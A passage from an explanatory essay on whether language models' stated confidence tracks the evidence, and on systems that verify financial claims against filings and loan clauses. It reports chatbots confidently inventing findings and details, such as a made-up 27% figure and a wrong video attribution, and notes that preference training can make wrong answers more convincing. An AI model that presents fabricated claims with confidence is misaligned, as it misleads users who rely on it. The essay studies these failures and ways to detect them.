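Stated confidence can miss such errors too. The same researchers had DeepSeek write 100 biographical claims with a confidence score for each. The scores averaged 92% for claims that Wikipedia supported and 83% for the five it contradicted, one of which scored at least 90%.

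### Evidence that confidence guides behavior

Despite these failures, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that models have a usable sense of their own uncertainty. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions and recorded the token probability of each answer, adjusted to match accuracy on a separate set of questions. They then repeated the 1,000 questions with an added option to abstain.

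GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, mostly those where its earlier confidence had been low. Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as question difficulty did. At about 77% confidence, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 64% to 69%, so it abstained on many questions it could have answered correctly.

To test whether confidence caused the abstentions, Kumaran and colleagues changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activations separately over 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, then used the difference between the averages to push the model toward high or low confidence on new questions. Abstentions fell from 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence to 7% with the strongest push toward high confidence. The researchers defined high confidence partly by a low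 probability of abstaining, so the difference between the averages may also reflect a general readiness to answer.

Stated confidence helped predict whether the model would abstain, even after controlling for token probability, but it was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. Both seem to capture only part of the information the model holds internally.

DeepSeek and Qwen models gave similar results, but all of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and the behavior depended on the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of the questions, so the researchers left it out of the analysis. Gemma largely ignored the instruction to abstain below a given confidence level, which had worked for GPT-4o, and the researchers tried 20 paraphrases before choosing one that Gemma followed. A model that never says "I don't know" may therefore have useful internal confidence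 that it would act on if prompted differently.

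## Comparing stated confidence with the evidence

A calibration score describes a model's record over many claims, but a reader usually has a single answer and must decide how much weight to give its tone. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarize a study that Illingworth had co-written. According to the summary, the study proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study analyzed poems about environmental change, did not examine memory, and does not contain the 27% figure. Illingworth points out that a number like this makes a sentence feel checked, and caught the error only because the paper was familiar.

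### The argument against trusting the tone

The case for ignoring confident wording has two premises and a conclusion:

1. How strongly a reader believes a claim should depend on the evidence available to that reader.
2. An answer's stated confidence can change while the claim and the evidence stay the same.
3. Therefore, confident wording alone should not make the reader believe the claim more.

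The words "available to that reader" matter in the first premise. A chatbot may have opened Harrow Mills' accounts before writing that revenue rose 12%, but if it doesn't link to or quote them, the reader has no evidence beyond the claim itself.

Meyer and colleagues confirmed the second premise by testing differently worded confidence questions. A user can produce a larger change by asking the chatbot to sound more decisive.

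The conclusion doesn't quite follow, though. A smoke alarm sometimes goes off because of burnt toast, but it is still evidence of a fire. What matters is whether confident wording is more common with true claims than with false ones. Bayes' rule shows by how much it should change belief:

odds after reading = odds before × (share of true claims worded confidently ÷ share of false claims worded confidently)

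If a chatbot words 95% of its true claims and 95% of its false claims confidently, the fraction equals 1, and its tone should not change a reader's estimate of whether a claim is true. The argument therefore works only with a stronger second premise, that the chatbot's tone has little or no connection with whether its claims are true.

### When confidence is evidence

The best objection is that some speakers' tone does have that connection. If it has rained on 90% of the days when a forecaster gave a 90% chance, the next "90%" is good evidence of rain, even for someone who can't read a weather chart. The forecaster's confidence is part of the listener's evidence, so the first premise supports believing the forecast.

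A forecaster's record is the reason to believe a claim they make with 90% confidence. The same figure from someone with no known record is much weaker evidence. A chatbot's record has to come from similar claims under similar prompts, since both the task and the prompt affect its confidence. The record also has to be long enough. If 90 of 100 earlier claims made at 90% confidence were true, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. If 18 of 20 were true, it is about 13 points.

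A chatbot's expressed doubt can be more informative than its expressed confidence. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* notes that chatbots may misjudge their confidence, but that when one admits low confidence, that is a good sign its answer can't be trusted. Bayes' rule shows how both can be true. Suppose 80% of a chatbot's claims on a subject are true, and it confidently states 95% of the true ones and 85% of the false ones. Confident wording then raises the chance that a claim is true from 80% to only 82%, while a hedge lowers it to 57%.

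Even a well-calibrated chatbot's confidence adds little once the reader has seen the evidence. If the chatbot is confident because it read a company's annual report, a reader who treats the report and the confidence as separate evidence counts the report twice.

People tend to give machines too much credit. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* quotes the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which found that leading models still gave confident but wrong answers at significant rates. The safety report added that people follow wrong advice from automated systems because they overlook signs of error or trust the system's judgment over their own. Better models may not solve this. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warns that people might stop checking AI if it is accurate often enough.

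### Judging a claim without its wording

To compare wording with evidence fairly, the checker has to assess them separately. The procedure has four steps:

1. *Write the bare claim.* The checker removes the words that express certainty. "Harrow Mills' revenue clearly rose 12% in 2025" and "Harrow Mills' revenue possibly rose 12% in 2025" both become "Harrow Mills' revenue rose 12% in 2025".
2. *Judge the support.* A person or judge model receives the bare claim and the evidence, but not the original sentence, and returns one of the three verdicts.
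3. *Rate the wording.* A second person, or a separate model call, receives the original sentence without the evidence or the verdict, and rates how certain it sounds.
4. *Cross-tabulate.* The checker matches each verdict with its rating and counts the combinations.

Judging the evidence and the stated confidence separately helps keep each judgment from influencing the other. Citation markers can make an answer seem better supported, and a word like "undoubtedly" might do the same. A rater who knows that the evidence confirms a claim may also find "probably" more timid than another reader would. A judge model needs a separate conversation for each step, because it can use anything earlier in the same conversation.

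Suppose the procedure gives these results for an answer with 50 claims:

| Verdict on the bare claim | Confident wording | Hedged wording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Insufficient evidence | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Refuted | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 42 | 8 | 50 |

Evidence supports 68% of all claims and 71% of the confident ones, so a confident tone is almost no help in choosing which claims to rely on. The 12 confident claims without support are the ones to correct first. Only eight claims are hedged, so their 50% support rate is too uncertain to show whether the chatbot hedges the right claims. DeepTRACE's overconfidence measure applies to a whole answer, while this table can be traced to individual sentences.

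### Hedges that belong to the claim

Some cautious words are part of what a sentence asserts. "Aspirin may cause stomach bleeding" is true because some patients bleed and most don't. Without "may", the sentence could mean that aspirin makes everyone bleed, and a strict judge would reject it.

A useful test is whether a word such as "may" would still belong if the writer had all the evidence. In the sentence about aspirin it would, so it stays. In "Harrow Mills' revenue may have risen 12%", it expresses the writer's uncertainty, which the accounts would resolve, so the checker removes it.

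Some sentences can be read in two ways. "The new drug may cause liver damage" could mean that it harms some patients, or that nobody knows yet whether it harms any. The claim to check is the same in either case: that the drug damages some patients' livers. The stated confidence differs, because the writer asserts the harm outright in the first reading and hedges it in the second. If the context doesn't settle which reading is meant, the checker should record both.

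The test also preserves several other kinds of wording that a program would mishandle if it deleted every word on a list of hedges. "About 12%" allows for a rise of 12.3%, and "associated with" is a weaker claim than "causes". In "management says revenue will probably rise", "probably" is part of management's forecast, and deleting it would make the forecast sound firmer than it was. A claim can also be about a probability. "The bank puts the chance of default at 30%" describes the bank's estimate, which a document can confirm, whereas "I'm 30% sure it will default" expresses only the speaker's confidence.

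### Overstated and understated claims

A claim is overstated when its wording is too confident for the evidence, and understated when its wording is not confident enough, as when a writer with the audited accounts at hand says that revenue "may" have risen. Neither term describes whether the claim is true. Tayebi Arasteh (2026) gathered 395 medical practices that had been standard until a randomized trial overturned them, as part of a collection of clinical claims for *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*. Nearly all appeared to have strong evidence beforehand, so a doctor who confidently recommended one at the time may have been wrong without overstating the evidence. Anyone who recommends it just as confidently today is wrong and also overstates the evidence.

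The definitions are harder to apply when the evidence is mixed or the certainty word has an unusual role:

| Sentence | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Revenue rose 12%." | An unaudited company announcement | Slightly overstated. Adding "according to the company" would match the wording to the evidence. |
| "Revenue certainly rose 12%." | Two reliable reports, one giving 12% and the other 9% | Overstated about the size of the rise, but not about the fact that revenue rose. |
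| "Revenue possibly rose 12%." | Accounts showing 2% | Refuted. The hedge softens the error, but the figure still needs correcting. |
| "The 2026 forecast is certainly unreliable." | The company missed its last five forecasts by a wide margin | Not overstated by much. The certainty is about the forecast's reliability, so the checker judges that and not the forecast itself. |
| Ten confident claims, then "Some of these figures may be wrong." | Support for seven of the ten | The three unsupported claims are still overstated, because the warning doesn't identify them. |

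The three verdicts are too coarse for claims that evidence makes likely but can't establish, such as forecasts. For these, the checker can compare the probability that the evidence supports with the probability that the wording conveys. If Harrow Mills met six of its last ten revenue forecasts and nothing else is known, a reasonable starting estimate of its chance of meeting the next one is 60%. People read "very likely" as about 85%, so "revenue will very likely meet the forecast" overstates the evidence by about 25 percentage points. The 60% is rough because it comes from only ten forecasts and assumes that the next one is like the others.

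A writer can fix an overstated claim by weakening the wording or finding better evidence. If the claim is important, it is worth looking for better evidence first.

### Asking models to grade clinical evidence

Medical organizations grade evidence on formal scales, so a model's statements can be tested against those grades. Tayebi Arasteh collected 45,134 short clinical claims from six public sources, of which 20,611 had a grade that could be placed on a four-level scale from "high" to "very low". Tayebi Arasteh asked 22 open models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, to grade the evidence behind 3,093 of these claims. The models received only the claim, not the studies behind it.

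Six models didn't produce usable grades. The median accuracy of the other 16 was 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing, and adding eight graded examples to the prompt didn't raise it. The stated grades had almost no correlation with the real ones.

Tayebi Arasteh also trained a simple classifier to predict the grade from each model's activations as it processed the claim. The classifier's median accuracy was 47%, and its scores correlated with the real grades at 0.34. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models encode more about the strength of evidence than their answers express.

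The gap between 47% and 22% makes this conclusion look stronger than it is. Of the 3,093 claims, 1,501 were graded "low", so a program that always answered "low" would have been right 49% of the time. The classifier was also trained on 14,425 graded claims, while the models were given at most eight.

The correlation shows that the activations contain information related to the grade, but that information seems to be mostly vocabulary. A classifier that used only the words and letter sequences in the claims had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with a median of 0.72 for the activations. Combining the two didn't beat the text alone for any of the 22 models. When Tayebi Arasteh trained the activation classifier on two of the three grading systems and tested it on the third, its AUROC fell to 0.52, close to chance.

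The grades may be partly at fault. About 96% of them came from Trialstreamer, a database that automatically scores reports of clinical trials for risk of bias. Tayebi Arasteh divided those scores into three bands, so "low" usually meant that a trial fell in the middle of this collection. A model that saw one sentence about the trial could hardly have known that. The results are a good reason to distrust these models' grades when the models see only the claim, but they don't show how well a model can grade evidence it is given.

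### Confidence that responded to the evidence

Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, put the evidence in the prompt, using 45 invented patients whose memory problems came from either probable Alzheimer-type disease or depression. The evidence ranged in five steps from strongly favoring one diagnosis to strongly favoring the other, and at each step it was clear, conflicting or incomplete. Nazzal gave GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial model, every case in three prompt formats. The model chose a diagnosis, gave its confidence, and indicated whether it needed more information.

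The model's confidence followed the evidence to some extent, averaging 85% when the evidence was strong and clear and 64% when it was balanced and incomplete. Missing information lowered confidence by about 5 points, after accounting for the strength of the evidence. Conflicting information had almost no effect, which is a serious gap because it is as good a reason for doubt as missing information.

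The worst results were for patients with moderate evidence of Alzheimer-type disease and some signs of depression. The model was right in four of nine trials, but its average confidence was 73%. Those trials involved only three patients, so the exact gap between confidence and accuracy is uncertain.

In the balanced cases, the evidence favored neither diagnosis, so the model's confidence should have been about 50%. It was 64% to 71%, although the model also asked for more information every time. Naming the two diagnoses in the prompt instead of labeling them A and B lowered confidence by 3 points, more than half the effect of missing information.

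Stronger models can instead be underconfident. GPT-5.5 correctly diagnosed every case that had a correct answer, but its average confidence was only 79%, so its diagnoses were understated by the definitions above.

### Confidence that didn't respond

The result was very different in a study of patient records. Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, had Qwen 2.5 7B predict acute kidney injury in 300 hospital patients from tables of diagnoses, vital signs and laboratory results. For comparison, they trained XGBoost, a conventional prediction program, on 8,000 other patients, and it was right 82% of the time. They then gave Qwen the five factors that XGBoost had relied on most for each patient, four example patients with known outcomes, or both.

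| Prompt | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's data only | 49.0% | 85.6% |
| Data and XGBoost's main factors | 52.0% | 85.6% |
| Data and example patients | 68.3% | 93.7% |
| Data, factors and example patients | 75.3% | 93.9% |

Confidence depended on whether the prompt contained examples. Adding XGBoost's factors to a prompt with examples raised accuracy by 7 points and confidence by 0.2. When the prompt contained only the patient's data, Qwen identified none of the patients with kidney injury, yet its average confidence was 86%.

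Qwen's confidence hardly helped distinguish the patients it got right from those it got wrong. With examples in the prompt, its confidence had an AUROC of only 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Dasula and colleagues got better estimates by training a second program to predict whether Qwen was right, mainly from how far Qwen's stated reasons differed from XGBoost's. This raised the AUROC to 0.71 and reduced the calibration error from 0.25 to 0.08.

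### Why the clinical results differ

The three studies required different kinds of judgment. Tayebi Arasteh's models had to grade evidence they couldn't see. GPT-4.1 nano had a short description that contained everything relevant in textbook terms. Qwen also had the relevant data, but in a long table of coded values, where the useful patterns come from thousands of earlier patients. The studies also used different models, so comparing them can't isolate what caused their results to differ.

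The most plausible explanation is that stated confidence follows evidence better when the evidence is in the prompt and the model can interpret it. *Rethinking LLM Verification* (Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues, 2026) provides some support by keeping the models and questions the same. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 judged each possible answer to 1,000 medical questions as true, false or unknown, once from memory and once using only a supplied chain of medical facts.

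With the supplied facts, GPT-5.5's confidence separated right from wrong judgments more clearly. When it had to choose between true and false, its accuracy rose from 89% to 96%. DeepSeek-R1 answered "unknown" for 0.3% of the options from memory and 3.6% with the facts. The instructions that came with the facts ruled out outside knowledge, so a gap in the facts was a reason to abstain. The facts came from experts' explanations of the questions, so they were much tidier than ordinary search results.

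This suggests that a checker should ask for confidence only after supplying the evidence, and should look for conflicts between sources separately. The checker still needs a blind verdict, because Nazzal's model was overconfident in some cases even when given all the evidence.

### Repeated questions about public information

The same problem affects public information, where the evidence also changes over time. The daily questions in Full Fact's benchmark ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the answers by hand. Their criteria also included consistency and civic responsibility, which covers balance and whether an answer spreads misinformation.

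None of the chatbots repeated the main false claims about the sensitive civic questions, but some presented outdated information as current or missed that a policy or figure had changed. Such an answer may have a genuine source, but an old document shows only what the rule was at the time. An answer that states without qualification that the rule still applies overstates that evidence.

Asking daily also reveals errors that a single test would miss. The benchmark's title, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, describes such a case. If both answers sound equally confident, someone who asks only on Sunday has no reason to suspect a mistake.

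In a separate Full Fact trial that began in February 2026, reporters checking a false claim circulating online wrote a neutral question about it and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models just before publishing their article. They found 39 major errors in five months. In one, ChatGPT wrongly matched a video of a fire in Glasgow to footage from a named street in Tel Aviv, and supplied an Israeli news outlet and an exact date, details that can look like evidence to a reader.

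The reporters asked again after publishing their articles, when better evidence was available online. Some models corrected themselves, often citing the fact check, while others repeated the error. Grok withdrew a false claim about Zohran Mamdani and then wrongly stated that Mamdani wasn't the mayor of New York.

The 39 errors don't give an error rate without the total number of answers. Google objected that the trial used out-of-date Gemini models through a channel for developers, and said that when it retested the same claims on the Gemini website, the site consistently debunked them. OpenAI made a similar point about ChatGPT, and added that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the actual images or videos. These objections make the trial weak evidence about the products most people use.

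### Whether explanations help readers find errors

Chatbots often explain their answers, and these explanations could give readers a better basis than tone for judging them. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines error verifiability as the degree to which an explanation helps a reader tell whether an answer is right.

To measure it, they first have a rater judge each answer without the explanation. This produces four groups: right answers that the rater accepted, right answers that the rater rejected, wrong answers that the rater accepted, and wrong answers that the rater rejected. A rater then judges the answers with the explanation. The score is

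verifiability = average, over the four groups, of the share of answers judged correctly with the explanation

Each group counts equally, however many answers it contains. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts every answer will also be right 90% of the time. That rater's verifiability score is only 0.5, because their accuracy is 100% on both groups of right answers and 0% on both groups of wrong answers.

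In a small test, 19 students judged answers to competition-level math problems. They were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them. Each figure comes from about 150 judgments, so the difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the explanations helped.

Zhu and colleagues used judge models as raters for their larger tests, which covered seven models and five question sets. The most accurate models tended to have the lowest verifiability, mainly because raters were worse at catching those models' errors. This may be partly because strong models fail on harder questions, where errors are difficult to spot whatever the explanation says.

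Training on people's preferences may also make errors harder to catch. In a test with grade-school math, Zhu and colleagues looked at wrong answers that raters had accepted without seeing an explanation. When the raters saw explanations from Tulu 3.1 8B, they caught 72% of these errors with the version from before this training and 60% with the version from after it. The researchers suggest that the training makes explanations of wrong answers more fluent and so more convincing.

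Changing the style of the explanations didn't reliably help. Zhu and colleagues tried numbered steps, more formal writing and simpler language, and all three lowered verifiability on the grade-school problems. They also tried hedging the answers in which the model had the least confidence. The gain was usually below 0.02, and the best policy was often to hedge every answer or none. The models' confidence was too poor a guide to which answers needed a hedge.

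Two methods did improve verifiability, and both added information. For math, a model compared the answer with several alternative answers and pointed out where they disagreed, which raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each claim in the explanation, and another model added notes next to claims with problems. This raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09. The gains are modest, and judge models gave the scores, so the methods still need testing with people.

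The results suggest that readers need to know why a claim is in doubt. Changing "Harrow Mills' revenue clearly rose 12%" to "Harrow Mills' revenue may have risen 12%" makes the sentence less misleading but doesn't help readers find the mistake, while a note that the accounts show a rise of 2% does.

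## Checking claims in financial analysis

A note that a company's accounts show a different figure from the one claimed helps a reader only if both figures measure the same thing, and in finance they often don't. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) reproduces Apple's income statement for its 2025 financial year, which shows revenue of $416.2 billion, gross profit of $195.2 billion, operating income of $133.1 billion and net income of $112.0 billion. "Apple's profit margin" could therefore correctly be 46.9% (gross), 32.0% (operating) or 26.9% (net).

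### What a financial number needs

A financial figure can be checked only with five details, and an answer can get any of them wrong while copying the digits correctly.

| Detail | Typical mistake |
|---|---|
| Company | The figure belongs to a subsidiary, not the whole group. |
| Period | The figure covers a quarter, or a financial year that ends in September, not a calendar year. |
| Unit | The table is in thousands and the answer says millions. Or a margin goes from 20% to 22%, which is a rise of 2 percentage points, and the answer says it rose 2%. |
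| Currency | The answer gives a dollar figure in pounds without converting it. |
| Definition | The answer compares one company's gross margin with another's net margin. |

Definitions cause the most trouble, because some popular measures have no standard one. For example, companies reporting EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization) often add back other costs as well, so two EBITDA figures may not be comparable.

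Many figures in financial writing don't appear in any source document because the writer calculated them. A search for "46.9%" won't find Apple's gross margin in its income statement, which lists revenue and gross profit but not the margin. The checker has to find both figures, choose the right formula and redo the arithmetic.

### Company filings and XBRL

Public companies in the United States file an annual report, called a 10-K, and quarterly reports, called 10-Qs, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The financial statements in these filings carry machine-readable tags in a format called XBRL, short for eXtensible Business Reporting Language. A tagged figure is called a fact, and its tags supply most of the details in the table above. For Apple's research spending, a program can read:

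| Part of the fact | Content |
|---|---|
| Concept | Research and development expense |
| Period | Financial year 2025 |
| Unit | US dollars |
| Value | 34,550 million |

Filings also record how items add up to subtotals. Each item has a weight of +1 or −1:

subtotal = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

Apple's total operating expenses are research and development plus selling, general and administrative costs, or $34,550 million + $27,601 million = $62,151 million. Subtracting them from gross profit gives operating income. A program can repeat these calculations without working out the layout of a table.

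XBRL tags don't remove every ambiguity. The standard concept ProfitLoss includes profit that belongs to outside shareholders in a company's subsidiaries, while NetIncomeLoss leaves it out. A checker that picks the wrong one will reject a correct answer. XBRL also records only what the company reported, so a mistake in the accounts will be in the tags too.

### FinGround: a different check for each type of claim

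*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) sorts the claims in an answer into six types and checks each type differently. The system first retrieves passages and tables from company filings, keeping each table cell with its row and column headings, and then splits the answer into claims.

| Type | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | "Total revenue was $42.3 billion" | Match the value, unit, period and company with a table cell |
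| Temporal | "Revenue declined in Q3 2024" | Compare the dates |
| Entity and attribute | "The CFO is Jane Smith" | Match the person with the role |
| Comparative | "Revenue grew 15% year-over-year" | Recalculate the change |
| Regulatory | A reference to an SEC rule | Look the rule up |
| Computational | "Gross margin was 62.4%" | Rebuild the formula and recalculate |

For a computational claim, the system chooses one of 47 formulas, takes the inputs from table cells and accepts the claim if the result is within 0.5%. In the last example, the recalculated margin is 58.1%, so the claim fails. A model that only compares texts can miss this error even with the right table, because the table doesn't contain the margin.

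Financial experts labeled each claim in the test set, FinHalu, which has 1,200 answers by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Computational claims were the least reliable type, with 28% contradicted or lacking evidence, compared with 8% of regulatory claims. FinGround's detector, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on GPT-4o's labels, had an F1 score of 91.4 for finding contradicted or unsupported claims. Self-RAG, the best existing system, scored 79.1. FActScore, the method first used on biographies, scored 76.7 overall and 58.4 on computational claims, where FinGround scored 90.2.

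FinGround's retrieval and its claim checking contributed about equally to its effect on FinQA, a set of questions about earnings reports. Without FinGround, 18.6% of the claims in GPT-4o's answers were contradicted or unverifiable. Giving GPT-4o the passages that FinGround had retrieved lowered this to 11.3%, and the full system, which also checks claims and rewrites those that fail, lowered it to 3.6%.

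The answers themselves hardly became more accurate. FinQA accuracy rose from 73.4% to 75.1%, and overall accuracy in the paper is slightly lower for FinGround (71.2%) than for GPT-4o (71.9%). An answer made up of supported claims can still be wrong, for instance if it correctly reports net income when the question was about operating income.

FinGround's detector is weakest on small errors. It found only 71% of errors in which the wrong figure was within 5% of the right one. About half its false alarms involved hedged wording such as "approximately", and another 31% involved restated figures, where a company has revised an earlier number and both versions are in its filings.

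Rewriting a claim can also introduce a new error. One answer gave the improvement in operating margin as 3.2 percentage points. Operating income was $12.1 billion on revenue of $52.3 billion, up from $10.8 billion on $49.1 billion, so the improvement was 23.1% − 22.0%, or 1.1 points. FinGround's corrected version gave 1.2. The system introduced new errors in 4.1% of the claims it rewrote, so it also needs to check its corrections.

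Twenty-four analysts used FinGround for four weeks at one financial firm. They strongly preferred references to an exact table cell over references to a paragraph, because a cell reference let them verify a figure in seconds. They most valued a plain statement of how an answer conflicted with its source, such as the source giving $4.2 billion where the answer gave $4.8 billion.

### VeriFin: checking a number against tagged facts

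VeriFin has a narrower task, which is to decide whether to accept one numerical answer about a company's filing. It treats the answer as untrusted and works out the expected value separately:

1. The system retrieves passages from the filing, and an answer model writes an answer.
2. A language model plans the check by listing the measure, period, unit, inputs and formula that the question requires.
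3. A program matches every input to an XBRL fact with the right concept, period and unit, and takes the value from the filing.
4. The program looks for an authority for the formula. This can be the question itself, the filing's own subtotals, a prepared list of financial definitions or a definition in the filing's text.
5. A solver called Z3, a program that determines whether a set of mathematical conditions can all hold together, compares the result with the answer.

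The answer passes if

|calculated value − claimed value| ≤ τ

where τ is half of the last digit the filing reports. Apple reports in millions, so τ is $0.5 million. For total operating expenses, VeriFin would accept $62,151 million and reject $62,152 million. If it can't establish an input or the formula, it abstains.

The third and fourth steps make this method useful because neither the figures nor the formula comes from the answer being checked. The subtraction itself could be done with a calculator. A judge model that reads the answer first may use its mistaken formula and then confirm that the arithmetic is right.

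Hall and colleagues built a test set, XBRLFiling, with 600 questions about subtotals in the 10-K filings of 28 US companies. They masked the subtotal in the evidence, so the models had to calculate it. The main baseline was a judge model that received the question, the evidence and the answer. Except for the 166, the judge's counts of correct answers below are calculated from the precision and accuracy in the paper.

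| Answer model | Judge: correct accepted | Judge: wrong accepted | VeriFin: correct accepted | VeriFin: wrong accepted | VeriFin: correct rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 124 | 456 | 74 | 0 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40 | 167 | 35 | 0 | 73 |
| Qwen3 30B | 166 | 87 | 304 | 0 | 63 |
| GPT-5.5 | 554 | 1 | 560 | 0 | 37 |

VeriFin's most impressive result is for Qwen3 30B, where it accepted 83% more correct answers than the judge and no wrong ones. Two other verification systems accepted 34 and 27 wrong answers from the same set. All 304 answers VeriFin accepted were correct, so the 95% confidence interval for its precision is 98.8% to 100%.

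GPT-5.5 makes far fewer errors for a checker to catch. It answered 597 of the 600 questions correctly, and VeriFin rejected 37 of those correct answers while catching the three wrong ones. VeriFin was more useful on TAT-DQA, a set of 403 questions that combine text and tables. The judge accepted nearly every GPT-5.5 answer on that set, including 31 wrong ones. VeriFin accepted 282 correct answers and no wrong ones, but it abstained on 80 questions and rejected 28 correct answers, which someone would have to review by hand.

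Most of the false rejections Hall and colleagues describe came from the system misreading the question. In one, it checked a correct answer for 2025 against facts for 2026. In another, it confused the value of property and equipment before depreciation with the value after depreciation. The solver's arithmetic was exact in both cases.

The XBRLFiling results may also overstate how well the method works, because Hall and colleagues built the questions from the same subtotal relationships that VeriFin consults. Of the 59 measures in VeriFin's list of definitions, 19 were written for FinanceBench, another of the test sets. VeriFin abstains on figures without usable tags or an established formula, and it can't check questions that require only qualitative interpretation. It therefore can't check a claim such as "management has been disciplined with costs", even though the cost figures behind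 it may be easy to verify.

### FormaFin: turning loan terms into formulas

Some financial claims depend on a contract as well as the accounts. A loan covenant is a financial condition that a borrower must satisfy, such as keeping total debt at or below three times EBITDA. *FormaFin* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) tests whether a language model can translate such a clause into a formula once, so that a solver can apply the formula to new figures every quarter.

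Suppose a borrower has debt of $60 million and EBITDA of $25 million. The lender usually wants three answers:

- *Does the borrower comply?* Yes, because 60 ÷ 25 = 2.4, which is below 3.
- *How far could earnings fall?* The limit is reached at EBITDA of 60 ÷ 3 = $20 million, so earnings have a cushion of 20%.
- *How much more could it borrow?* The limit is 3 × 25 = $75 million, so it has room for another $15 million.

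Real clauses are harder because the limit may change on set dates or after events such as an acquisition. FormaFin's formula therefore includes the reporting date and any such conditions as well as the financial figures.

Few loan agreements come with a formula, so Hall and Eiers used the limits in the clauses as a training signal. A larger model first wrote formulas for 1,000 clauses, and the 789 that passed the filters became training examples for a small model. They then trained the small model on other clauses, using the Z3 solver to test each formula it wrote just inside, at and just outside the limit. For a maximum ratio of 3.0, a correct formula must allow 2.94 and 3.0 and reject 3.06. Training with this reward gave a final accuracy of 94.8%, compared with about 91% when a judge model scored whether the formula looked right.

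The test set, CovenantBench, has 143 clauses from 108 loan agreements and 2,527 questions about constructed borrower figures. In the baseline, a 7-billion-parameter model read the clause and figures and answered directly, scoring 64.8%. The same model scored 94.8% when it wrote a formula for the solver. Qwen3.8-27B, the best model at answering directly in the main comparison, scored 88.8%.

The gap was widest for the earnings cushion, at 34% against 95%. Direct readers often noticed that a borrower had broken a covenant but couldn't calculate by how much. When a borrower was 1% to 5% past a limit, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model recognized the breach 83% of the time but calculated the earnings shortfall correctly 28% of the time. A lender that tested only whether a model recognizes breaches would miss this weakness.

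FormaFin's formulas can also check other models' answers. They caught between 95.6% and 99.7% of the errors, depending on the model. The lowest figure was for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had answered 97% of the questions correctly and made about 76 errors. The formulas flagged about 72 of those errors, along with about 140 correct answers, so roughly two of every three warnings were false. As the models being checked improve, a checker that wrongly rejects even 5% of correct answers will raise mostly false alarms.

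Hall and Eiers reduce this problem by comparing formulas from two separately trained models. The Z3 solver either proves that the formulas always agree or finds a case where they differ, which goes to an analyst. Where they agreed, the formulas flagged at most 0.8% of correct answers. Agreement doesn't prove that a formula is right. On 19 of the 132 clauses where two models agreed, their shared formula differed from the reference, usually because it applied a limit before the limit took effect.

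FormaFin takes the borrower's figures as given. An agreement may take pages to define EBITDA, but the test supplies it as a single amount, so FormaFin would not catch a borrower's mistake in calculating it. Two language models, one of them Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote the reference formulas, and Hall and Eiers kept only the clauses on which both models agreed. This favors simple clauses and may have inflated Sonnet's 97% score. On clauses with date schedules or special conditions, FormaFin's accuracy fell to 88.8%.

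### AI and professional reports compared

An investment report combines reported figures with forecasts, a valuation and a recommendation. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 reports by analysts at two firms with AI reports on the same companies and quarters. The AI reports came from the 2025 deep research agents of OpenAI, Google, xAI and Perplexity. GPT-5 scored the quality of each report from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). In an earlier small trial, its scores had matched those of experts in 80% of comparisons.

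| Measure | Firm A analysts | AI agents, Firm A format | Firm B analysts | AI agents, Firm B format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, out of 4 | 2.84 | 2.02–2.31 | 1.96 | 1.55–1.78 |
| Error in revenue forecasts | 10.6% | 18.7–24.7% | 21.7% | 16.9–23.6% |
| Error in forecasts of earnings per share | 27.6% | 27.2–39.1% | 3.7% | 10.3–34.6% |
| Target price reached at six months | 40.0% | 44.1–57.1% | 55.6% | 43.5–53.8% |
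| Buy or sell call in the right direction at six months | 53.3% | 61.8–76.9% | 83.3% | 61.5–75.0% |

The analysts at both firms wrote better reports than any of the agents, but their forecasts were not consistently better. Firm A's reports scored highest for quality, but its buy and sell calls had the worst six-month record. Firm B, whose reports scored lower, had the best record.

The records on share prices are weak evidence, because they cover only 25 companies over two quarters and leave out "hold" recommendations. The paper's main table lists 76.9% for OpenAI's agent on six-month direction in the Firm A format, but another table lists 66.7%. The agents may also have had an advantage, because Haque and colleagues generated the AI reports after the analysts had published theirs, sometimes after the company had announced its results. They instructed the agents not to use later information,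 and nearly all the cited sources met that restriction, but a model may have read or remembered later information without citing it.

Haque and colleagues also checked the agents' claims against their citations. In the Firm A format, the cited sources supported 86% of claims for OpenAI, 76% for Perplexity, 70% for Gemini and 53% for Grok. Gemini had the highest quality score of the four but ranked third on support. In the Firm B format, it again had the highest quality score, but its sources supported only 45% of its claims, mostly because the links were generic, changing or inaccessible.

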